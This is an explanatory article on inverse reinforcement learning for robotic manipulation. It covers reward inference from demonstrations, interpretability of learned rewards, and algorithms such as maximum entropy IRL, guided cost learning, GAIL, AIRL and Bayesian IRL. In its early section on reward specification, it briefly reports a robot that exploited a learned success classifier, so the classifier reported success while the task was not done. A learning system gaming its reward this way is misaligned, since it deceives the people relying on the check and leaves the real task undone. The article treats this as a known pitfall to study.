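# Inverse reinforcement learning for robotic manipulation, and whether the learned reward functions are interpretable

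## What does it mean to infer a reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from recordings of someone performing a task. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number for how desirable it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible.

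Robot arms are an obvious use for IRL because people can show manipulation tasks far more easily than they can specify them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, define manipulation as a robot's ability to perceive its surroundings, plan, and control its effectors to change the physical world, for instance by grasping, moving or using objects. Advocates of IRL also claim that a reward is short and explicit enough for someone to check before the robot acts on it, so a robot that learns this way deserves more trust than one that merely copies demonstrations.

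### A mug, a laptop and a person

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a task that recurs in this literature, in which a seven-joint arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person.

The state is everything relevant about the scene at one moment: the angles of the joints and the positions of the mug, the laptop and the person. An action is a command that moves the arm a little, and a policy is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in that run. Merker and colleagues represent each trajectory by 21 waypoints. The same policy can produce different trajectories because the starting state varies and motors and objects do not respond identically each time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and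 colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a trajectory as the probability of its first state multiplied, for each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. Researchers call this description, once it includes a reward, a Markov decision process.

The reward depends on features, which are measured quantities. Merker and colleagues use four for the coffee task: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup is (1 when it stands straight, 0 when it lies on its side). Each feature f has a weight w, and the reward of a state s is the weighted sum

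R(s) = w1 f1(s) + w2 f2(s) + w3 f3(s) + w4 f4(s).

A positive weight on distance to the laptop means farther is better. The total reward of a trajectory is the sum over its waypoints. Many authors discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the mug can pass through either of two points, with the same height and tilt at both. The first is 0.10 m from the laptop and 0.60 m from the person, and the second is 0.40 m from the laptop and 0.25 m from the person. If both distances have weight 1, the first point has a reward of 0.70 and the second 0.65, so the arm moves the mug past the laptop. Doubling the weight on distance from the laptop changes the rewards to 0.80 and 1.05, so the arm moves the mug past the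 person instead.

### Why people do not simply write the reward down

That sensitivity is a large part of the problem. Most people would agree that the arm should avoid both the laptop and the person, but few could say how many centimetres of distance from one are worth a centimetre of distance from the other. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) makes the same point about self-driving cars, whose designers would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward may be easy to state in English but hard to express in terms of the states a robot can measure. In their experience, and that of engineers they had talked to, people tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

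Even a single feature can take some thought to define. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), "keep away from the person" means that the arm must stay farther away when it moves in front of the person than when it moves at their side, so one fixed distance is not enough. A list of sensible features can also leave out the purpose of the task. The four-feature reward above has no term for delivering the mug. This does no harm in the simulation of Merker and colleagues, because every trajectory runs from a given start to a given goal in the same number of waypoints. An arm free to choose its own path and stopping time would get the most reward by holding the mug upright in the far corner of the room indefinitely.

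Sometimes a reward depends on a quantity that is not available. In an experiment in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a Franka arm had to set a mug on a plate, but the set-up could not track the objects automatically. An operator therefore labelled the reward by hand at a keyboard to train a comparison method that needed one. A classifier trained to recognise success can replace the operator, but it can be wrong. Robohub describes a robot that used such a classifier as its reward for pushing an object onto a marker. The robot moved its arm in a way that was absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier reported a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker.

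*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) concludes that a robot should treat even a hand-written reward as evidence about the designer's true objective, gathered in the environments the designer had in mind, and should act cautiously in other environments. IRL makes a similar inference from people's behavior instead of a written reward.

People supply that evidence in several ways. They can guide the arm by hand while the robot logs its joint angles. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes short guided movements that each teach one feature. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop, for example, the person places the arm over the middle of the laptop and draws it away as far as they would like it to stay. People can also control the arm remotely, as in the mug-and-plate task, where the demonstrator used a keyboard to record 15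 episodes totalling 1,802 steps, or about 120 per episode. Other methods don't use a robot, such as recording with a portable gripper fitted with a camera, or filming someone doing the task with their own hands. Video is easy to collect, but it contains no joint angles or motor commands, and a human arm bends in different places from a robot's.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

The most direct way to get a working robot from such recordings is to copy the person's actions. Behavioural cloning pairs each recorded state with the action the person took there and trains a policy to predict the action from the state, without using a reward. Abbeel and Ng noted in 2004 that most existing methods worked like this, and the approach is still widely used on robot arms.

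The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning is drift. A cloned policy that strays a few centimetres from the demonstrated path reaches states that no demonstration covered, so its training data doesn't show what to do there. This problem appeared early with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the 1980s. The human driver never strayed far from the path, so the network had no examples of how to get back to it. A later method, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert give the right action for the states it reaches, and adds those actions to the training data. Cloning can therefore overcome drift if the expert has time to label the new states.

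One reason to infer a reward instead of a policy is that a reward can be much simpler to specify. If the range of each of the arm's seven joints is divided into only ten positions, the arm has ten million configurations. A policy must supply an action for every one of them, and for every place where the laptop and the person might be, while the reward above has only four weights. The reward is this simple partly because another program has to find the laptop and measure the distance to it, and the robot still has to compute a policy from the reward before it can move.

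Transfer is the more practical argument for inferring a reward. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, a policy cloned from the old scene may carry the mug straight over it, but a reward for staying away from the laptop still applies. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays the same. This holds for the right reward, but demonstrations from one scene may not reveal it, because many rewards fit the same demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts the argument against cloning but points out that demonstrations from a single fixed environment leave an ambiguity specific to that environment. To address this, it proposes choosing the environments in which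 the expert demonstrates.

A reward written as a weighted sum of features is also easier to inspect than a neural network trained to copy actions. If the learned weight on distance to the person is zero, an engineer can see that in the list of weights before the arm moves near anyone. The network has no corresponding entry to check. However, IRL does not require rewards of this form. Researchers also infer rewards that are themselves neural networks, and these are no easier to inspect than a cloned policy.

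According to the online forum LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, partly because the rewards that people and animals pursue can't be observed directly. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then formalised the problem by characterising the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. It also presented methods for choosing one reward from that set, including a method for the realistic case in which only a finite number of trajectories is available. The set is always large, and it includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good.

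Abbeel and Ng built on this in 2004 with the linear reward. They called it a founding presupposition of reinforcement learning that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but their paper does not test this. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals (such as its discounted total distance from the laptop or total uprightness). They proved that a robot whose totals match the expert's therefore does about as well as the expert, whatever the expert's weights are. They also said that their algorithm may never recover those weights. This founding result therefore guarantees good performance in the environment of the demonstrations, but not that the learned weights show what the expert wanted.

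### Three claims about a learned reward

Three statements are logically independent but easy to confuse: that a person can read the reward, that an explanation of the reward is accurate, and that the reward is what the human intended. The mug example alone shows that they are independent.

Merker and colleagues start with a teacher who attends to the laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to the person, despite caring about that distance. Suppose the algorithm returns a weight of 0.7 on distance to the laptop, 0.6 on uprightness, and zero on distance to the person. This reward is easy to read, but it omits something the teacher cared about. Now suppose the robot's screen displays the description "keeps the mug away from electronics and people", which the software took from the task description and never compared with the weights. That explanation is also false, because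 the reward gives no weight to distance from the person. A hurried user who trusts the screen will not benefit from the weights being readable.

A neural network that turns camera images into a number could replace the four weights. Nobody could usefully read the network itself, but moving objects about in the images with a separate program might show that the number falls whenever the mug comes near a dark rectangle. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate method produces after training. If it is exactly right, the network's reward is not the intended one, because it also penalizes moving the mug near a dark place mat, and the teacher only wanted to protect a laptop. The explanation is valuable here because it exposes that mistake.

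A network trained on better demonstrations might rank every path as the teacher would, with or without place mats, but it would still be unreadable. If the apple were beside the laptop in all the test images, the explaining program might also attribute the laptop's effect to the apple. Everyone involved would then misunderstand why the robot was doing what its teacher wanted.

Interpretability is also a matter of degree. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe an earlier version of the task, in which the arm holds a cup upright and does not pass above electronics. That version used about 95 yes-or-no features, including histograms of distances to objects and of the gripper's orientation. Each weight is as easy to read as any of the four above, but working out what all 95 favour together takes longer. Comparing weights also requires knowing the features' units and ranges.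 A weight of 0.5 on a distance in metres and a weight of 0.5 on uprightness look equally important, but over a small table the distance may vary by only half a metre, while uprightness can range from 1 to −1. A reward is usefully interpretable if a person can work out from it what it favours and predict where the mug will go.

A learned reward doesn't need to match the teacher's weights exactly, since doubling every weight leaves the best path unchanged. It is faithful if a robot that optimises it behaves well by the intended reward, including in scenes that the demonstrations did not cover. To test this, researchers need to know the intended reward, so they usually specify it themselves. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a simulated human taught a real six-joint arm to avoid a laptop and keep a cup upright.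 The simulated human optimised a known formula, which the experimenters could use as the right answer.

When real people give the demonstrations, the reference formula may itself be wrong. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024) compares demonstrations given in extended reality, where computer graphics overlay the real scene, with demonstrations on the physical arm. For the feature that keeps the robot out of the space in front of the operator, both kinds led to similar errors against the reference formula and a wider zone of low reward than it prescribes. The paper's explanation is that the human preferred the robot to stay farther away than the formula requires, in which case part of the measured error comes from the formula.

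## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn demonstrations into a reward?

Most IRL algorithms start with a guess at the reward, which can be as uninformative as a weight of zero on every feature, and correct it repeatedly. In each round, they predict how someone pursuing the current reward would behave, compare the prediction with the demonstrations, and adjust the reward to bring the prediction closer to the demonstrations. In the coffee task, for example, the algorithm might predict paths that pass 10 cm from the laptop, while the teacher's paths pass 40 cm from it. It would then raise the weight on distance to the laptop and predict again.

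Most of the computation in this loop goes into predicting how someone would behave under a given reward. This is itself a planning or reinforcement-learning problem, and the algorithm has to solve it again after every adjustment. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) points out that most early IRL algorithms did this, which requires an efficient planner and perfect knowledge of how the world responds to each action. Both are usually unavailable for complex robots. The later algorithms differ mainly in how they reduce this computation.

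The methods also differ in how they compare the prediction with the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng compared average feature totals, which is enough to guarantee good performance. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many policies can produce the same totals, and that Abbeel and Ng give no principled way to choose among them.

Inconsistent demonstrations cause a further problem. Maximum margin planning, an alternative from 2006, looks for weights under which the demonstrated path scores higher than all others by a clear margin. Suppose a teacher carries the mug around the laptop four times out of five and straight past it once. No reward can make both routes clearly the best, so the method can't fit all five demonstrations well. Ziebart and colleagues note that this happens often, either because people are imperfect or because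 the planner's model omits something that affected their choice.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues deal with both problems by predicting a probability for every trajectory instead of a single best one. Let F(τ) be the list of feature totals for a trajectory τ, and let f̃ be the average of those totals over the demonstrations. The predicted probabilities P(τ) must reproduce that average:

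Σ P(τ) F(τ) = f̃, where the sum runs over all trajectories.

Many sets of probabilities usually satisfy this condition. Maximum entropy IRL picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With two trajectories, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 50% and zero when one is certain. It does this because any other choice would favour some trajectories over others without support from the demonstrated feature totals.

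This principle leads directly to a formula for the probabilities. The standard way to maximise a quantity under constraints is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Let w be the list of multipliers for the features, and λ the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity to maximise is then

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + w · (Σ P(τ) F(τ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(τ) − 1).

Here w · F(τ) means that each feature total is multiplied by its own multiplier and the results are added up. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

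−log P(τ) − 1 + w · F(τ) + λ = 0.

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(w · F(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w · F(τ)).

The multipliers are reward weights, and w · F(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory, so the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of this reward. Dividing by Z, the normalising sum (or partition function), makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. Under this model, the teacher sometimes takes a worse path but rarely a very bad one.

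It remains to find the weights. Ziebart and colleagues choose those that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w · f̃ − log Z(w).

Differentiating log Z(w) gives Σ P(τ) F(τ), which is the average that the model predicts. The gradient of L is therefore

f̃ − Σ P(τ) F(τ),

or the demonstrated feature average minus the predicted one. If the teacher's paths contain more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up, and if they contain less, it goes down. This is the correction step of the loop in its simplest form. When actions have certain outcomes, L has no false peaks, so small steps along the gradient lead to the best fit. At that point the gradient is zero and the feature averages match, which means that Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still applies.

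### Fitting a reward to two paths

Suppose the arm can take only two paths, each described by two features, length and closeness to the laptop. Path A has length 1 and closeness 1, and path B has length 2 and closeness 0. The teacher takes B in 80% of the demonstrations, so the average length across the demonstrations is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, and the average closeness is 0.2.

With both weights at zero, the two paths have the same reward and the model gives each a probability of 50%. It predicts an average length of 1.5 and an average closeness of 0.5. The gradient is the demonstrations' averages minus these predictions, (1.8 − 1.5, 0.2 − 0.5) = (0.3, −0.3). The table shows what happens if the algorithm adds the whole gradient to the weights at each step.

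| Steps taken | Weights (length, closeness) | Predicted share of path B | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 50% | (0.30, −0.30) |
| 1 | (0.30, −0.30) | 65% | (0.15, −0.15) |
| 2 | (0.45, −0.45) | 71% | (0.09, −0.09) |
| 5 | (0.63, −0.63) | 78% | (0.02, −0.02) |
| Limit | (0.69, −0.69) | 80% | (0, 0) |

With the limiting weights of 0.69 and −0.69, path A has a total reward of 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 and path B has 2 × 0.69 ≈ 1.39. Their exponentials are 1 and 4, so Z is 5 and the probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5, as in the demonstrations.

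With only two paths, the feature averages determine the probabilities completely, so the entropy principle isn't needed. It is needed if we add a third path, C, with length 1.5 and closeness 0.5. The demonstrated averages are still 1.8 and 0.2, which would fit a teacher who takes A 20% of the time and B 80%, but also one who takes B 60% of the time and C 40%. The maximum entropy solution lies between these, with about 8% for A, 68% for B and 24% for C. C gets a substantial probability even though the teacher never took it, because the model can distinguish paths only by their features, and C's are exactly halfway between those of A and B.

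### Predicting behaviour without listing every path

Real tasks have far too many paths to list. On a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves per step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them with an algorithm that first works backwards from the end of the task. For each state, it computes the sum of the exponentiated rewards over all the ways of continuing from there. The probability of an action is the share of this sum that comes from continuations starting with that action. The algorithm then works forwards from the starting state, using these probabilities to calculate how often the person is expected to visit each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and adding up the results gives the predicted feature totals. On the grid, each pass takes only about 8,000 small calculations (20 steps × 100 cells × 4 moves).

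They tested the method on taxi routes in Pittsburgh, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. The demonstrations came from 25 drivers and covered over 100,000 miles. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. The differences were statistically significant but modest. To save time, the researchers limited the comparison to a set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

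Road networks are convenient because a driver's actions have predictable outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of the outcomes along it. They justify this by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The approximation overvalues risky actions. Suppose that pushing a mug into place succeeds half the time, for a reward of 4, and fails half the time, for a reward of 0. The average reward is 2, but the algorithm averages the exponentials of the rewards, which are about 54.6 and 1, and so treats the push as equivalent to a guaranteed reward of about 3.3.

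Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis developed maximum causal entropy IRL, a version for environments where actions have uncertain outcomes. Later adversarial methods build on it. It measures the entropy of the person's choice of action in each state, rather than the entropy of whole trajectories. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s, plus a bonus for the entropy of later choices. Because Q averages the rewards themselves, the uncertain push is worth 2.

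### Guided cost learning

Working through states instead of paths is still impractical for a robot arm. Even with only ten positions for each of the seven joints, there are 10^147 possible sequences of 21 waypoints. The backward and forward passes avoid listing these sequences, but they need a table with an entry for every state. In one of the simulated tasks in *Guided Cost Learning*, the state consists of 26 numbers describing joint angles, positions and velocities, so allowing ten values for each number would give a table with 10^26 entries. The passes also need the probability of every outcome of every action, which nobody knows in advance for an arm that pushes against objects of unknown weight and friction.

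Finn and colleagues therefore estimate the normalising sum from a limited number of trajectories that the robot actually runs. Let q(τ) be the probability that the robot's current policy produces the trajectory τ, and suppose it has produced M of them. Then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τ)) / q(τ),

where R(τ) is the total reward and the sum runs over the M samples. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the policy produces some trajectories more often than others.

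The two fitted paths, A and B, have exponentiated rewards of 1 and 4, so the true value of Z is 5. Suppose the robot's policy takes path A 90% of the time. In a typical batch of ten runs, nine take path A and contribute 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 each, and one takes path B and contributes 4/0.1 = 40, so the average is 5. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten runs takes path B, and then the estimate is only 1.1. If the policy takes A 20% of the time and B 80%, each run contributes exactly 5 (1/0.2 or 4/0.8), so even a single run gives the right answer.

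The best policy to sample from is therefore one that already behaves as the reward predicts. Earlier methods of this kind sampled uniformly or close to the demonstrations, and their sampling distribution stayed fixed. Guided cost learning improves the sampling policy and the reward together. It works in rounds:

1. The robot runs its current policy a few times and adds the resulting trajectories to its collection.
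2. The algorithm adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more probable, estimating Z from the collection.
3. It improves the policy under the new reward, with a bonus for keeping the policy's behaviour varied and a limit on how far the policy can change in one round.

As the reward improves, the policy produces more trajectories in the regions that matter for estimating Z. Earlier algorithms planned from scratch after each adjustment of the reward. Guided cost learning instead adjusts the reward inside the policy-optimization loop, making only one small improvement to the policy before adjusting the reward again.

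The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features. Finn and colleagues use a neural network that takes the robot's state as input and outputs a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The gradient has the same structure as with a linear reward, where the derivative with respect to each weight is the corresponding feature total, but it now uses the derivative of the total reward with respect to each network parameter. The algorithm averages these derivatives over the demonstrations and subtracts their weighted average over the samples, with each sample weighted in proportion to exp(R(τ)) / q(τ).

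If a small batch of samples contains nothing similar to the demonstrations, the network can raise the reward of the demonstrations without limit, because the estimate of Z barely changes. Finn and colleagues report that this happened often in practice, and they prevent it by adding the demonstrations to the samples. The probability that a human teacher produces a particular trajectory is unknown, so the algorithm approximates it by fitting a normal distribution to the demonstrations.

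The networks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters and only a few dozen demonstrations to learn from, so Finn and colleagues also added two penalties. One discourages rewards that change abruptly from one moment to the next. The other discourages rewards that fall during a demonstration, because someone reaching for a target usually gets steadily closer to it. These penalties help select a sensible reward, but they add assumptions about the task. The second would be a poor fit for wiping a table, for instance, where the hand keeps returning to where it has been.

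Finn and colleagues tested the estimate on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations generated from a known distribution. They measured how far the learned behaviour was from that distribution using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Summed over 100 time steps, the divergence was about 231 with the true probabilities of the demonstrations and rose only to about 273 with the approximation. Leaving out the importance weights gave roughly the right average path but far too much variation around it, while leaving out the bonus for varied behaviour gave no variation. The same algorithm then learned to place a dish in a rack and pour almonds with a real robot arm.

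### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a robot that only has to imitate should first learn a reward and then learn a policy from it.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* compares policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The paper proves that if maximum causal entropy IRL can choose any reward function, and reinforcement learning then optimises that reward, the resulting policy has exactly the same occupancy measure as the expert. The reasoning parallels the derivation of maximum entropy IRL, where the reward weights are multipliers that enforce a match in feature totals. In this proof, each state-action pair has its own constraint, and the reward is the full list of multipliers. An algorithm that matches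 the occupancy measures directly can therefore reach the same policy without learning a reward.

Exact matching would be a mistake with real data, because a few dozen demonstrations cover a tiny fraction of the states an arm can reach, and an exact match would keep the robot out of all the others. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, instead uses a classifier to match the demonstrations approximately, as in generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates images while another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the robot's policy takes the place of the image generator.

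Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon reverse the labels, so their D is high for the robot's own behaviour.) Training alternates between two steps. The discriminator learns to separate the robot's latest trajectories from the demonstrations, and the policy then takes a small reinforcement-learning step to lower the cost log(1 − D(s, a)), which is low where D is high. If training succeeds, the robot's behaviour is so close to the expert's that the discriminator can separate the two no better than chance.

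Once the policy matches the teacher, the discriminator is also useless as a reward. In the two-path example, the choice between paths can be treated as a single action. Initially the policy takes each path half the time, while the teacher takes B 80% of the time. Given equal amounts of data from each, the best possible discriminator assigns path B a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62 of coming from the teacher, and path A 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29. The policy therefore shifts towards B. If it overshoots and takes B 95% of the time, the values become 0.46 for B and 0.80 for A, and the policy shifts back towards A. When it takes B 80% of the time, both values are 0.5 and the discriminator no longer favours either path.

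The discriminator's output depends on what the robot is currently doing as well as on what the teacher wants. Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a "local cost function" that gives the policy a learning signal. The final discriminator would not train a new robot to favour either path.

GAIL imitates experts well. In nine simulated control tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a simulated reaching task, however, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations. Ho and Ermon also report that GAIL needed about as many interactions with the simulator as training the original expert from the true reward. That many interactions are manageable in simulation, but on a physical arm each one takes time and may break something.

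### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

A discriminator can yield a reward if it has the right structure. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proves that a sample-based form of maximum entropy IRL is mathematically equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator receives, as an extra input, the generator's probability of producing each sample. Because this input already describes how the robot behaves, the discriminator only has to learn the reward.

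Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AIRL), turned this result into a practical algorithm. The equivalence concerned whole trajectories, but their experiments showed that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories learned poorly. AIRL judges one step at a time, with the formula

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s)).

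Here s′ is the next state, π(a|s) is the probability that the robot's current policy takes action a in state s, and f is a neural network. Training alternates as in GAIL, except that the policy maximises log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D reduces this to f − log π(a|s), so f acts as the reward and the term −log π(a|s) encourages varied behaviour, as in maximum entropy IRL.

When training succeeds, D is 0.5 everywhere, just as in GAIL. But the formula for D includes π, so D can equal 0.5 only if exp(f) equals π, and by then π is the expert's policy. In the two-path example, f ends up at log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for path B and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for path A. The difference is 1.39, which matches the difference in total reward that maximum entropy IRL found, so f still distinguishes the paths even though D is 0.5 for both.

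Even so, f is not yet a good reward to take to another scene. In a task with many steps, it converges to the advantage of each action, which is how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. An advantage depends on the layout in which the expert worked. If moving left was best because the laptop stood on the right, f rewards moving left, and will keep doing so after someone has moved the laptop. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics of the training environment. To separate the two, they divide f into parts:

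f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g is the reward to keep. The network h scores each state, and γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory, the discounted differences in h cancel except at the beginning and the end. Adding such differences to a reward is called potential-based shaping, and it does not change which policies are optimal.

To see what h contributes, suppose the only reward is 1 for delivering the mug, and γ is 0.9. Ignoring the entropy bonus, a state is worth 1 at the goal, 0.9 one step away, 0.81 two steps away and 0.73 three steps away. Let h equal these values, and let g be zero everywhere except at the goal. From two steps away, a move towards the goal gives f = 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a move away from it gives f = 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.81 ≈ −0.15. The discriminator can therefore distinguish good moves from bad ones along the whole route, even though g contains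 only the reward for delivering the mug. Without h, g would have to encode a preference for every move.

After training, the user discards h and the discriminator and keeps g. When Fu and colleagues want a reward that transfers, they make g depend only on the state, written g(s). They prove that g(s) then equals the true reward up to a constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets certain conditions.

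Restricting the reward to depend on the state alone can make imitation worse. On four standard simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, unrestricted AIRL performed about as well as GAIL, so learning a reward barely reduced performance. On one of these tasks, teaching a two-legged "half-cheetah" to run, AIRL scored about 1,840 with an unrestricted reward, close to the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only reward. A reward better suited to transfer may therefore be worse for reproducing the original behaviour.

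Adversarial training remains difficult in general. *Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (An, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robot hands and similar devices, lists unstable training, sensitivity to settings and mode collapse among the drawbacks of GAIL. In mode collapse, the policy reproduces only some of the ways the expert performs the task.

### Bayesian IRL

Maximum entropy IRL, guided cost learning and AIRL all return a single reward. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that demonstrations usually contain too little information for that. Their method returns a probability distribution over rewards instead. It starts with a prior, which states how plausible each reward is before anyone has seen a demonstration, and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

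P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R).

To calculate how probable the demonstrations are under a reward R, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the total reward the expert can expect after taking that action and then behaving optimally. The parameter α represents confidence in the expert's skill. If α is zero, the expert acts at random and the demonstrations provide no information about the reward. If α is very large, even one action is strong evidence against any reward under which it would be a poor choice.

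Suppose two candidate rewards could explain the choice between paths A and B, and both are equally plausible beforehand. Under the first, the teacher takes B 80% of the time, and under the second, 50% of the time. After five demonstrations, four of them along B, the probability of the first reward rises from 50% to 72%. After ten, eight of them along B, it is 87%. The maximum entropy fit is the same in both cases because the share of B is the same, while the Bayesian result also reflects the amount of evidence.

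The designer uses the prior to state what kind of reward to expect. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated around zero when most states are probably unimportant, and one that favours extreme values when only a few states are goals. They also show that Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm is a special case. When the expert's policy is fully known and optimal, that algorithm returns the most probable reward under the first type of prior. When several quite different rewards are plausible, the most probable one can be unrepresentative, so Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average.

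Computing the distribution exactly is too hard, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from it. It starts from a random reward and repeatedly proposes a small change. It accepts the new reward if it fits the prior and the demonstrations better, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that depends on how much worse it fits. Over many steps, the time spent near each reward becomes proportional to that reward's probability. Each step needs Q*, which means solving the planning problem. Because a small change in the reward often leaves the best policy unchanged, PolicyWalk keeps the current policy and updates it only when another action has become better. In simulated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, far fewer than a robot arm has, the average of the sampled rewards was closer to the true reward than the result of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies.

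Ziebart and colleagues criticise Ramachandran and Amir's assumption that an expert compares only the best outcome of each action. They describe three equally good paths between two points, where two of the paths begin with the same move. Their own model gives each path a probability of one third. Under the assumption they criticise, the two possible first moves are equally likely, so the path with its own first move gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. These probabilities change on the return journey, because the paths branch differently in that direction. The inferred reward can therefore depend on how the designer has divided the task into decisions.

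Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot with a distribution over rewards minimises its expected loss by acting as if the average reward were the true one. But the average hides some useful information. If half the probability belongs to rewards for putting the mug on the left coaster and half to rewards for putting it on the right one, the average makes both coasters moderately good. The individual samples show that one coaster is probably wrong and that one more demonstration could settle which.

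## How has it been made to work on robot arms?

Robot arms are harder for IRL than taxi routes or small simulated problems, partly because describing an arm takes so many numbers. When Finn and colleagues taught a PR2 robot to put a plate in a dish rack, the state consisted of 32 numbers: seven joint angles, the three-dimensional positions of three points on the gripper, and the velocities of all of these. Hands with several fingers have still more joints, and An and colleagues say they are hard to control partly because they make contact at many points at once.

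Contact also leaves little room for error. A centimetre matters little when a gripper is moving through free space, but it is enough to make a peg miss its hole and hit the table. Finn and colleagues needed a fairly complex cost even to generate expert demonstrations of peg insertion in simulation. They used w d² + v log(d² + α), where d is the peg's distance from its target position and w, v and α are constants. The squared term is almost flat close to the target, but the logarithm is steep there if α is small, so the cost still falls noticeably as the arm corrects the last few millimetres.

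Often the robot can locate objects only with a camera, and most pixel values in an image are irrelevant to the task. Finn and colleagues tried to learn a cost directly from pixels in 2016, but too many different costs fitted the data. Demonstrations are also scarce, and the 20 to 30 they collected for each real task covered only a small part of the ways the task could vary.

If the demonstrations show a person's hands, the robot's body also differs from the demonstrator's. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person would probably scoop up all five, while a two-fingered gripper might have to carry them one at a time. The movements differ throughout, even though the result is the same.

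### Selecting features for a reaching arm

*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) simplifies the problem with path integral IRL, an algorithm that assumes only that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning better than slight variations of the same movement. The learned cost therefore doesn't have to rank the demonstration above completely different routes. This suits an arm with many joints, which has too many possible routes to search them all.

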